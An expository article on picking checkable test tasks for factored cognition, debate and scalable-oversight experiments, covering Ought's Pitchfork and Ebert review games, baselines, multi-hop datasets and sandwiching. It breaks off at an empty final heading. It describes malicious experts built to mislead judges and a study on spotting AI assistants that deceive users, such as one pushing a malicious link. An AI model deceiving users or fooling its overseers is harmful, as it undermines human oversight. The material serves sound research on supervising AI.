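# Choosing test tasks with known answers for factored cognition experiments

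## What factored cognition is and what a test of it needs

Factored cognition is the idea that many people or computer models, each doing a small piece of work without seeing the whole problem, can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a project on it from 2018, first with human participants and later with language models. Its staff had large, vague questions in mind, such as which policies would effectively curb climate change. Such questions make the idea hard to test, because an experiment needs answers that somebody can check.

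Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the introductory page of the project, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has a computer and 15 minutes. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. But if she has never studied the relevant branch of physics, she probably can't explain what a field theory looks like in which supersymmetry (a conjectured symmetry between two classes of particles) is spontaneously broken. Now suppose she can give up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as she is and also has only 15 minutes, but works so fast that she gets its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step, every copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. It is an open question which tasks, if any, such an arrangement couldn't do.

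Some arithmetic shows why this isn't obvious. With 100 assistants per person, one step gives 25 hours of work and two steps give about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. But nobody gets more than 15 minutes, so nobody can spend months getting used to the concepts, as a physics student does. If the person at the top uses all 100 assistants, she has nine seconds for each answer, and everything she learns about supersymmetry has to come from what she can read in that time. More assistants will help if the understanding that the question requires can be conveyed in short messages, but not if only someone who has spent months on the subject can have it.

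The limit on each worker comes from Ought's goal of training machine learning systems to deliberate. The only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people deliberating in explicit steps, each in a narrow context, and then have a model imitate the steps and apply them repeatedly. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, researcher Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people want).

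### A small tree

A bounded worker is a person or model held to a fixed limit of this kind, on either time or text. Participants in Ought's first group experiments generally had 90 seconds each, and according to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), the frantic pace may have made the problems harder than necessary. The team came to prefer a cap on how much participants read and wrote, such as 400 characters. For a language model, the natural limit is a short context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

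The workers' questions form a decomposition tree. A very small one comes from a set of estimation questions that Ought compiled in 2019. The root question, at the top of the tree, is how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog. The worker who gets this question doesn't know the answer, so she asks two subquestions, one about the volume of the frog and one about the volume of one of its cells. Two other workers answer these, and she divides the first volume by the second to get her estimate.

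Each of the three questions is a node, and one bounded worker handles each node. Workers pass questions down the tree and answers back up. If the worker asked for the frog's volume can't look it up, he can ask for its length and width, which adds a level to the tree. The worker asked for the cell's volume doesn't need to know that the goal is to count cells. The question splits this cleanly because the worker at the root knows a formula that combines the two volumes. Much of the doubt about factored cognition concerns questions for which nobody has such a formula.

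### Producing answers and judging them

The frog tree is an example of factored generation, in which workers split up the job of producing an answer. Ought contrasts this with factored evaluation, in which they split up the job of judging answers that someone else has produced. In Ought's example, a participant in a generation experiment must answer the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" with a list of nouns. In the evaluation version, the participant must decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question. Ought switched from generation to evaluation in March 2019, partly because evaluating answers is often easier than producing them.

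The difference looks trivial with nouns, but it matters in an example from Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, where someone is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert advises against surgery, saying the possible complications outweigh the benefits. Another recommends it, saying it will pay for itself over ten years. The judge, who has to choose between them, knows too little to pick a side. But the judge can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the subject and settle a much simpler dispute about which factors come up in them. With that answer, and a similar one about the most recent clinical trial, the judge can decide which of two lists of relevant factors is better. The next questions are how surgery and glasses compare on those factors and what follows from the comparison. With those answers, the judge can return to the experts'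 original advice.

Each subquestion can go to a fresh judge, who also chooses between two rival answers and may ask further subquestions. This continues until a judge reaches a choice simple enough to make directly.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Ought calls a task closed if it is easy to check whether someone has completed it. Winning a game of Go is closed because counting territory shows who won. Increasing a company's revenue and getting Bob to buy a book are also closed. The corresponding open-ended tasks are designing a great board game, increasing the value the company creates for society, and finding a book that will help Bob. A large part of each open-ended task is working out what success means.

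Checking fails for several reasons. A decision's consequences may take years to appear and may then be hard to interpret. Good and bad answers can look equally good to a layperson. And the person asking has turned to experts because they know more than she does, so she can't follow all of their reasoning.

Factored cognition is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers need checkable answers to test it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes this problem for debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. If a question had an independent source of truth, developers would train their models on that source directly. Without one, they can't measure whether the debate led to the correct answer.

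The usual solution is for the experimenters to choose a question whose answer they know and keep that answer from the judge. In Ought's example, the experts read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. The judge, who can't read the article, must find out whether the plan could have worked. Similarly, because repeatable test settings are hard to find, debate researchers commonly use short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't seen, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

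This makes success measurable, but the result applies to open-ended questions only by analogy. A judge who can find the truth about an unread article might not be able to do so about a medical decision. Ought planned to narrow this gap by giving the experts more knowledge that the judge lacks (first articles, then books, then all of Google, then deep expertise) and by moving from questions with clear answers to questions about what people should do. The first change still seems to allow scoring against known answers, but the second gradually removes them.

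### Five demands on a test task

Several groups have listed the properties they want in a test question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine. *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, lists six, and Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* lists four. The lists overlap a good deal, and most of their items fall under five requirements.

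1. The experimenter knows the right answer, and there is only one. This is harder than it sounds. Barnes and colleagues ran into trouble with several questions that had looked promising: while writing arguments for the wrong side, they noticed that the question was underspecified and the "wrong" side had a reasonable case. They hoped that a change to the set-up of such a question would often leave it with only one correct answer.

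2. One bounded worker can't find the answer alone. If he can, a tree adds nothing. Experimenters check this by measuring how a single worker does without helpers.

3. A tree can find the answer with the time and people available. There must be something that a worker can check: nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw. Someone without the limit must also be able to solve the problem. In Ought's Relay experiments, strangers took turns of ten minutes each on mathematical programming puzzles, and solved 4 of the 40 they tried. Some of the participants couldn't have solved such puzzles with unlimited time either, so the low score says little about decomposition.

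4. There is no shortcut, meaning no way to the answer that bypasses the method under test. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, while the judge sees only a pixel or two. The judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since a human liar is slow at inventing them. The verdict would be right and would tell the experimenters nothing about AI debaters, who need not stumble in this way. Control conditions can expose some shortcuts of this kind.

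5. The task resembles the questions people care about. Barnes and colleagues moved from questions about texts to problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because the judge then has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. One of them is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Ought wanted tasks that involve more knowledge than any one worker can handle, and concepts that no one worker can learn in the time available.

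Even a task that met all five would leave some doubt. Ought expected that solving every task on its list would mean a system could probably solve much more complex ones with a bigger budget. But it didn't think this would show that the method works for everything, since new kinds of failure might appear only in very large trees.

### How the demands pull against each other

The most obvious conflict is between having a known answer and resembling real questions. "What career should I pursue?" is one of Ought's examples of a question worth answering well, but nobody knows the correct answer. An experimenter who instead asks what a reviewer thought of an album can check the answer, but loses most of what made the career question hard.

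A tree may also be unable to reach a known answer. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly show what a slinky does, but the team couldn't easily find a compelling explanation of why. A debater could only point to the video, which gave a judge no reasoning to follow.

Questions that are too hard for one worker tend to take too long to answer with a tree. Reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, took a single person 5 to 10 minutes, but Ought's participants needed at least one to two hours to answer them in pieces. Most attempts never finished because the sessions lasted one hour. Ought then brought in "oracles", participants with full information and no limit, to answer the subquestions that seemed least informative. This saves hours of work, but the result then depends on the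 assumption that ordinary workers could have handled those branches too. Evaluation didn't solve the problem. One of Ought's trees from 2019 grew to 42 subquestions, occupied 22 people and ran for more than two months without reaching an answer at the root.

Making test questions resemble real ones also makes it harder to rule out shortcuts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) uses debates about contested claims on COVID-19 and climate change, which are very realistic test questions. People already have opinions about such claims, and they may accept a plausible falsehood that fits what they believe. A judge whose prior belief happens to be right can also reach the correct verdict without learning anything from the debate.

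The ban on shortcuts is also hard to combine with known answers, because an answer that a whole field agrees on is usually written down somewhere. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports informal debates on theoretical computer science in which debaters could quote short mathematical definitions from Wikipedia but could not point to any page that answered the question directly.

### Where the known answers come from

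The answer that an experimenter scores against is the ground truth of the task. It can come from one of five places:

- Computation: a program or a proof yields the answer, as with a number puzzle.
- Construction: the experimenter builds or picks the input to fit the answer, as with the picture of a dog.
- Agreement of full readers: people who have read the whole text give the same answer.
- Expert verdict: specialists in the field agree on the answer.
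- Later event: the world settles the matter, as when the date of a forecast passes.

Questions whose answers are known by computation or construction have nearly certain answers, and researchers can make as many of them as they want. A large supply is useful because the questions may be needed for more than scoring results. For example, the AI company Anthropic (2023) described a debate experiment that also used questions with known answers to train the judge. However, these questions usually don't resemble real ones. The picture game meets many of the requirements, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* still rates it as "quite unrealistic".

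When people supply the answers, the questions can be more natural, but the answers are less certain and more expensive. The same paper treats an answer that experts agree on as only approximately true, but good enough for informative experiments. It recommends starting with synthetic tasks and moving towards realistic ones over time. *MoNaCo* (2025), a set of natural questions that each require many documents, shows how much work human answers can take. Crowdworkers wrote 1,851 questions and broke them into steps, but only 1,315 complete examples remained after people had annotated and validated the answers, a loss of almost three in ten. If the lost questions were mainly those whose answers were hard to pin down, which seems likely, the remaining set has a larger share of questions with definite answers than people really ask.

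A test can sometimes work when the experimenter knows only part of the correct answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly assigning names that sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows whom the employers should have called back, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't affect the decision. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a similar experiment with debate, in which judges would be scored on whether the name sways them. Unlike the employers, the judges would unavoidably know that they were taking part in an experiment.

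## Checking that one limited worker cannot already answer

Suppose a tree of bounded workers answers 62% of a set of questions correctly. You can't tell from that figure alone whether splitting up the work helped. One worker without helpers might have scored 60%. Or the questions might be so unclear that even someone who had read everything would score only 65%, in which case 62% is close to the best achievable score. To find out, experimenters give the same questions to other answerers, ranging from one with almost no information to one with all of it.

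### Four checks, from no text to all of it

The easiest check is to give someone the questions without the text. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, so a score well above that means some questions can be answered without reading it. The right option may be longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. The answerer may know the subject, or a language model may have been trained on the text. Workers in a tree could get such questions right without passing each other any information.

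The next answerer gets the question and one fragment of the text. A random fragment tests how well the question can be answered from any part of the text, for example by guessing from its subject or tone. A fragment chosen to match the question, such as the one that shares the most words with it, is a stricter check. If the matching fragment is enough, the answer is in one place, and a tree might do well on the task but so would a keyword search.

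The single-worker baseline gives one worker the same limit that applies at each node of the tree (45 seconds with a long story, for instance) and lets them use it however they like. The worker may skim, jump to the end or guess, and so can do better than a baseline that sees only a fixed fragment. The worker also needs the same skills and tools as the workers in the tree. If a strong model runs the tree and a weak one sets the baseline, the experiment compares the two models instead of testing decomposition.

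The last answerer reads everything and has no limit. This answerer's score is the full-information ceiling. If it is low, the likely causes are ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or a subject too hard for the readers. This answerer would probably have scored low on Ought's programming puzzles.

### A worked example

Take an invented set of four-option questions about long texts, with these scores:

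| Who answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 25% |
| Someone with the question alone | 35% |
| One bounded worker | 48% |
| A tree of bounded workers | 62% |
| Full readers | 90% |

The headroom is the gap between the ceiling and the single-worker baseline, which is 90 − 48 = 42 points. The tree scored 62 − 48 = 14 points more than the single worker, so it closed 14/42, or a third, of the headroom.

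Measured from random guessing, the tree would seem to have covered 37 of 65 points, or 57%, but one worker without any help had already covered 23 of those 37. Correcting the scores for lucky guesses leaves the tree's share of the gap between 48% and 90% at a third, because the correction stretches all differences between scores by the same factor. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, a score of 48% means knowing about 31% of the answers, 62% means about 49%, and 90% means about 87%.

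How many questions does it take to tell 62% from 48%? The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two separate sets of questions, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ (0.62 − 0.48)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. This gives 7.84 × 0.4852 ÷ 0.0196 ≈ 194.1, so about 195 questions per condition. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number, so telling 55% from 48% takes almost 800. Using the same questions in both conditions usually lowers the number, while asking many questions about a few texts raises it, since a worker who misreads a text may miss all of its questions.

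With 195 questions, the experimenter can be fairly confident that the tree helped, but can't tell precisely how much. The margin of error on the gain is about 10 points either way, so even if the headroom is exactly 42 points, the tree may have closed anything from a tenth to more than half of it. Ought's trees could take hours of work for a single question, which helps explain why human experiments have rarely used nearly that many questions.

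### Questions that turned out to need one step

Researchers who published reading comprehension questions often left out the first two checks. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran versions of them on five popular question sets. They made the question useless by pairing each passage with a random one, and made the passage useless by replacing it with unrelated or scrambled text. One set, bAbI, has 20 small tasks whose stories and questions come from templates. On 14 of these tasks, models that had only the passage got more than half of the answers right. On another, a model with only the question scored 91%, against 93% with both.

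They also tested a set that gives 20 sentences from a children's book and asks for a word missing from the 21st. For most kinds of word, one of their models did about as well with only the last of the 20 sentences as with all 20. This is weak evidence that the other 19 are unnecessary, because the model may have been unable to use them. It got only 22.6% of missing names right with all 20 sentences, while a different model reached 74.9%.

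SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, did much better. Kaushik and Lipton scored a model's answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 79.1 with both the question and the passage, 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the passage. SQuAD still can't test factored cognition, because every answer sits in a single paragraph that one worker can read. Question-only and passage-only checks therefore can't replace the single-worker baseline.

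HotpotQA looks like a much better candidate, since its writers meant each question to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The answerer gets these two and eight irrelevant ones. One question is about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo exists to protect. One paragraph connects the reserve with the bonobo, and another gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. A tree would split this question neatly into two subquestions.

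But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reserve doesn't matter. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that reads each paragraph separately and takes the answer from the most promising one. It can't connect two paragraphs, yet it scored 67 F1, close to the roughly 70 of the best published models. Graduate students also did well without both necessary paragraphs. On 200 questions of the bonobo type, they scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary ones missing.

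The team went through 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 needed two steps. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak to distract from the right one, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and 8 were one-step questions to begin with. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Questions that ask for a comparison, such as which of two writers was born first, were a better test, and the model was close to chance when it needed both birth dates.

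Better decoys were only a partial fix. When Min and colleagues chose irrelevant paragraphs that misled their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it rose to 60 after they retrained the model on paragraphs chosen the same way.

### Building questions that resist shortcuts

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds questions with several steps by chaining together simple questions from five existing datasets, rather than asking people to write them. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The simple questions already have answers, so the answer to each step is known.

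Chaining alone doesn't force a model to take every step. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability r. Taking all k steps succeeds with probability at most p^k, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability r regardless of k. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, taking every step works better on a two-step question (0.81 against 0.7) but worse on a four-step one (0.66 against 0.7). Making a question longer can make the shortcut more attractive, so Trivedi and colleagues wanted r to be smaller than p^k.

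MuSiQue filtered its question pairs to check that models needed the answer to the first question to answer the second. The team blanked out the first answer in the second question ("Who succeeded ____?"), had trained models look for the second answer in ten paragraphs, and dropped the pair if they found it. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. The first question had to be one that the models couldn't answer without its paragraph, and 74.5% passed. The team also kept questions, answers and paragraphs in the training data from appearing in the test data. Each finished question came with 20 paragraphs. The irrelevant ones contained answers to other simple questions, so that a model couldn't identify the useful ones by their style. Crowd workers then rewrote each chain as a natural question, which produced 24,814 questions of two to four steps.

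A model limited to one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on these questions, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA. It would have scored 59.2 without the filter and 85.1 without the separation of training and test data. People scored 78.0 and the best model scored 49.8, so models had plenty of room to improve.

Decomposition helped less on this set. The best model split each question into steps and answered them one by one, but a similar model that didn't split was only 2.5 points behind on one part of the data and 3.3 points ahead on another. The splitting model's score fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate from step to step. Training it on the correct decompositions raised its score by 9.4 points, but it remained far below people. So even with the right subquestions, answering them was a large part of the difficulty.

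### Where people fail in multi-step questions

Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested people on each part of the work separately. They recruited 40 crowd workers and excluded one whose answers made no sense. Given a multi-step question and its paragraphs, the workers answered correctly 80.2% of the time. They split 78.2% of questions correctly into simpler ones, answered 84.1% of ready-made simple questions correctly and, given the subanswers, combined them correctly 97.3% of the time. They did worst at judging whether a question needed one step or several. They got 67.9% of these judgments right, where random guessing would get 50%, after spending the whole session on examples of both kinds.

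By these figures, a tree would succeed about 54% of the time (0.782 × 0.841 × 0.841 × 0.973) if one worker splits a question in two, two others answer the halves, a fourth combines the results, and any mistake spoils the answer. A single worker with all the paragraphs got 80%. The 54% is probably too low, because a common mistake in splitting was to leave out an obvious final comparison, which a later worker could easily supply. It is also rough, since the study used only about six questions per task. But the study does show that a task must be hard for one worker before a tree can help, because handing work over introduces errors of its own.

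The questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Su and colleagues considered stricter than HotpotQA in requiring several steps. However, a one-paragraph model still scored 60.1 on it in tests by Trivedi and colleagues. Some of the crowd workers' direct answers may therefore have needed only one step, which could partly explain why people found it hard to tell the two kinds of question apart.

### Sandwiching

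When the helpers are AI models, the experimenter must also check whether the model could have answered without the person. "Sandwiching", a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, builds this check into the choice of task. The model has more relevant knowledge than the non-experts who supervise it, but experts have enough to grade its output. The non-experts use the method under test to try to get good work out of the model, and the experts stay out of the process until it's time to grade. For example, a layperson might try to get sound medical advice from a model, with doctors grading the result.

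*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to show that such an experiment could work in practice. It used MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long stories that participants had limited time to read. Participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. The result was encouraging because the method was very basic.

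Later work has made the 2022 result look less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because people talk longer about questions they find hard, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering if you know and otherwise copying the model.

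Suppose a person knows 30 of 100 answers and guesses the rest among four options, which gives 47.5 right on average. A model gets 60 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. With this strategy, the pair gets 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72, which is 12 more than the model alone, although the person never caught a mistake by questioning the model. If the model gets 95 right, the pair gets 96.5, a gain of only 1.5. Recchia and colleagues concluded that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the 2022 gains, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

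Their own experiments used questions that were hard for laypeople and on which the model was right 75% of the time. In one, with 192 participants, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the other, participants checked the model's answers online, some with research guidance from the same model. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The baselines for a tree should therefore include the score of someone who always accepts the model's answer.

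Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has non-experts work with a strong model on a document describing the software they want, and an expert judges how well the final document matches their intentions. Sandwiching does not work when no expert can grade the whole answer. For such tasks, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting weaker judgments, in which a specialist only rules out one answer as wrong. If a question has four options and the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, a model with 70% accuracy will choose the ruled-out answer 10% of the time. An experimenter who observes 10% can therefore calculate the 70% accuracy without knowing the right answers.

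### Choosing tasks for headroom in 2026

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, wanted to know whether people and an AI model together could beat either alone. They looked for varied, realistic questions with checkable answers, on which the model clearly beat laypeople. For transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving a user, they also wanted both people and the model to score below about 85%. They removed the assistants' written-out reasoning from these transcripts because it made the deception too easy to spot.

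The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources but left one source, SimpleQA Verified, out of the main analysis. GPT-5-mini, the model in the study, scored 98.3% on this set of short factual questions, which left almost no room for improvement. Partly because of this problem, the researchers had added another set of factual questions that require web searches. On the remaining test questions, the model scored 68.9%, and the majority answer of several people scored 49.9%.

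Even so, two of the checks had weaknesses. In one set of graduate-level science questions, the correct answer was always the first option, so a worker who noticed this could have answered every question correctly. People scored 44.3%, so most of them evidently didn't notice. In the other check, the "unassisted" participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI.

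The study tested decomposition on the questions where the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined the answers. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that this improved people's accuracy on these questions, but in their detailed results, accuracy on the 122 questions was lower with delegation (29.5%) than for people without it (35.2%) or the model alone (37.7%).

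The total combines tasks with very different results, though each task had few questions. Delegation raised the score from 9 to 11 out of 20 on questions that require combining several facts. On questions about long stories, the score rose from 6 to 10 out of 16, but the model alone also got 10, and people had answered almost none of the subtasks. On the graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 6 to 1 out of 12.

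On the deception transcripts, delegation got 0 out of 17 right, while people without it got 9. Participants were asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so random guessing would have got about half right. Delegation failed because the model split up the wrong thing. In one transcript, an assistant talking about gardening tries to get the user to click on a malicious link, and the model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats. None of them concerned the assistant's behaviour. The top-level split was at fault, so the result is little evidence about whether a better split would work. Without the 17 transcripts, delegation gets 36 out of 105 and people without it get 34, a negligible difference.

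The sample was also too small. Xu and colleagues planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on a gain of 1.6 points in an earlier study. The best combination of people and model chose one or the other for each question based on their confidence, and it gained only 0.4 points over the model alone. They estimate their chance of detecting a gain that small at 5.4%, barely above the false-alarm rate. By the formula above, detecting it with two separate sets of questions would take roughly 210,000 questions in each set.

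### Why a good task goes stale

A task passes these checks only for the particular workers tested. Language models used as workers change every few months, and the single-worker baseline is usually the score that changes most. The ceiling hardly changes, since it depends on how clear the questions are.

In the invented example, suppose that a new model raises the single-worker baseline from 48% to 80%. The headroom drops from 42 points to 10, and a tree that still closes a third of it now scores 83.3%. Even if the method is exactly as good as before, distinguishing its gain from chance now takes about 2,100 questions per condition instead of 195.

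A newer model can also use shortcuts that a test set was built to exclude. MuSiQue's filter removed questions that certain models from around 2020 could answer by skipping a step, so it can be relied on only for those models and weaker ones. Even before publication, about a fifth of the second questions failed when Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter with models trained on the finished questions. A later model that remembers who followed Sam Nujoma as president doesn't need the paragraphs. Published questions may also end up in a model's training data, as Xu and colleagues note about their own set.

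The limit on the worker can also disappear as models become able to read more text at once. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs of at most 300 words, or at most 6,000 words in total, which current models can read at once. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the set's decompositions to train a model, but at test time the model answers each question from its paragraphs without splitting it. Anyone who wants to test a tree on these questions today has to impose a limit, for example by showing each worker one paragraph, and has to measure the baseline again with the same model that will run the nodes.

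Tests with human workers stay useful longer than tests with models, because a person reading for 45 seconds will take in about as much next year as this year. But this holds only if experimenters can keep participants away from AI tools. Otherwise the human baseline will rise as models improve.

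## Album and film reviews hidden from the judge

When Ought published its *Progress update* in July 2018, it had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person at a time building a whole tree of questions in a web app called Mosaic. This showed little about whether workers can manage without the big picture, because someone who writes every question in a tree knows what each one is for. Ought wanted to know how much harder the work gets when each node goes to a different person, and planned cheap trials with about five participants.

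Ought's staff had also just had a bad experience with stand-in tasks. In a separate project, they had tried to predict people's considered judgments from their quick ones, using political statements and estimation questions. The project took about 400 hours of one researcher's time, and they learned little from it. They decided to wait until they could use data from factored cognition itself, since findings from a stand-in might not carry over. But factored cognition needed a test task too, and the one Ought had settled on by 2019, reviews and short articles that the judge hasn't read, was also a stand-in.

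### Two experts and an unread review

In the 2019 game, the root question is what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thinks of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, a little over 100 words, so he can never read the whole review. Two experts can, and each gives him an answer. One expert is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to make him accept a plausible but wrong answer.

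The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answer each question, and a new judge decides which expert to believe. The new judge may also ask up to six questions.

The experts may lie about almost everything, but not about what the review says or where it says it. Quotations are therefore the only facts that every judge can rely on. If neither expert quotes the review in a dispute, the judge has only their conflicting claims.

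Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, showed how this works with the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk. One expert answers that the ice ship would have failed because the approach had fundamental problems. The other answers that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. The judge asks for the best argument for one side and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. This favours the second answer, so he asks how strong the argument is.

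A new judge now sees only that question and two replies. According to one, the argument is strong. According to the other, some claims refute it, including the claim that the programme's makers didn't think the method would work at scale. She asks whether this claim would undermine the argument if it were true, and then whether it is true. The last judge chooses between two quotations from the article. According to the first, the makers found that pykrete was bulletproof. According to the second, they built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. Even without knowing anything about ships or the war, the last judge can see that the second quotation answers the question. This result goes back up the tree. The claim holds, so the argument is weak, and the first judge has a reason to reject the second answer.

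This question would need one of the checks from the previous section before it could count as a test. Most people would probably bet against an aircraft carrier made of ice, so a judge who asked no questions might pick the honest answer anyway.

The ground truth comes from the experts' roles. Stuhlmüller told his audience that one expert was instructed to be as accurate and honest as possible, and the other to write something that a reader of the whole article would clearly recognise as wrong. The accuracy of the scoring depends on how well the experts follow these instructions. An honest expert can misread a review, and a malicious one can accidentally write something defensible, especially about an opinion. The malicious expert was also rewarded for fooling the judge, while Ought relied on the honest expert's goodwill, so a lost game could mean that the honest expert hadn't tried as hard.

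### Why Ought split up the judging

Ought switched from generation to evaluation partly because that made answers easier to check. It also saw no point in using small pieces of work to rebuild abilities that an expert or model already has. If a model can write a good answer in one go, people only need a way to tell that it's good.

Another reason has to do with training. If a model learns from records of how people split up a question and then does something slightly different, the records don't show whether the difference matters. A judge who picks the better of two answers gives a usable signal about any answer, including one that no person has written.

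Ought also hoped to avoid large trees. It had been keeping generation trees manageable by having fully informed oracles answer whole branches, but somebody has to choose which branches ordinary workers then take on. The toughest test gives this choice to an adversary who wins by finding a branch where decomposition fails, and that game is already close to one with an honest and a malicious expert.

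But the trees in evaluation also grew large. If every judge uses all six questions, there are 6 subquestions at the first level, 36 at the second and 216 at the third. The unfinished tree had 42 subquestions, as many as the first two levels combined, and its 22 participants worked on 195 assignments. That is more than four assignments per subquestion, which isn't surprising, since each subquestion needs an answer from both experts and a decision from a judge.

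Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree, and everywhere else each accepts the other's answers. In a tree with three full levels, this cuts 258 subquestions to 3, but the game does not test whether judges could have handled the branches that the experts skipped.

Ought had expected that, with clear rules and feedback, participants would work out which questions to ask, but many of their strategies suited only the game's rules and Pitchfork reviews. A judge might learn to ask for the harshest sentence in the review, for instance, which helps with albums but not with questions about eye surgery. Some strategies were more general, such as splitting each answer into claims with evidence for each, or having the judge ask the experts which procedure to follow and then follow it, but Ought considered none of these sufficient.

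After months of these experiments, Ought had not shown that judges reliably pick the honest answer. It had not shown that they can't either, because some trees never finished and even skilled participants made careless mistakes. Ought decided to give each piece of work to several people and combine their votes, have its own staff design the strategies, and test those strategies on single-layer trees first.

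### Checking an argument one step at a time

In the next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought had the experts write out the whole argument in advance, so judges no longer had to think of questions. This resembles one of the 2019 strategies, in which the experts had to produce a complete argument in a standard format.

An expert reads a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and writes a root claim about it. The expert must be at least 90% sure that the claim is true, or equally sure that it is false. The expert then builds a claim tree, an argument for the root claim made up of subclaims and quotations supporting each one. A different expert adds rebuttals, which are quotations meant to undermine a step in the argument.

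One root claim, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer is glad that a film's political statement reached the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The review emphasises what the film says about Chinese history.
- It emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- It describes the politically charged reception.
- It shows excitement that the film is spreading despite the ban.

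This tree has five steps, one for the root claim and one for each of the four subclaims, and each judge sees only one step. Some judges see the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimate how likely the root claim is if all the subclaims are true. Others see one subclaim with its supporting quotations and rebuttals, and estimate how likely the subclaim is.

At least four people judged every step, and the researchers combined their estimates using a percentile and a threshold. Suppose four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. The method rejects the root claim if any step fails.

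Ought made this rule strict because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. The rule lets a single bad step expose a false claim, but it also requires every step of a true claim to pass. If each sound step passes 85% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with four steps is accepted only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 they judged the full tree. The researchers built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. They collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

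### The scores at three depths

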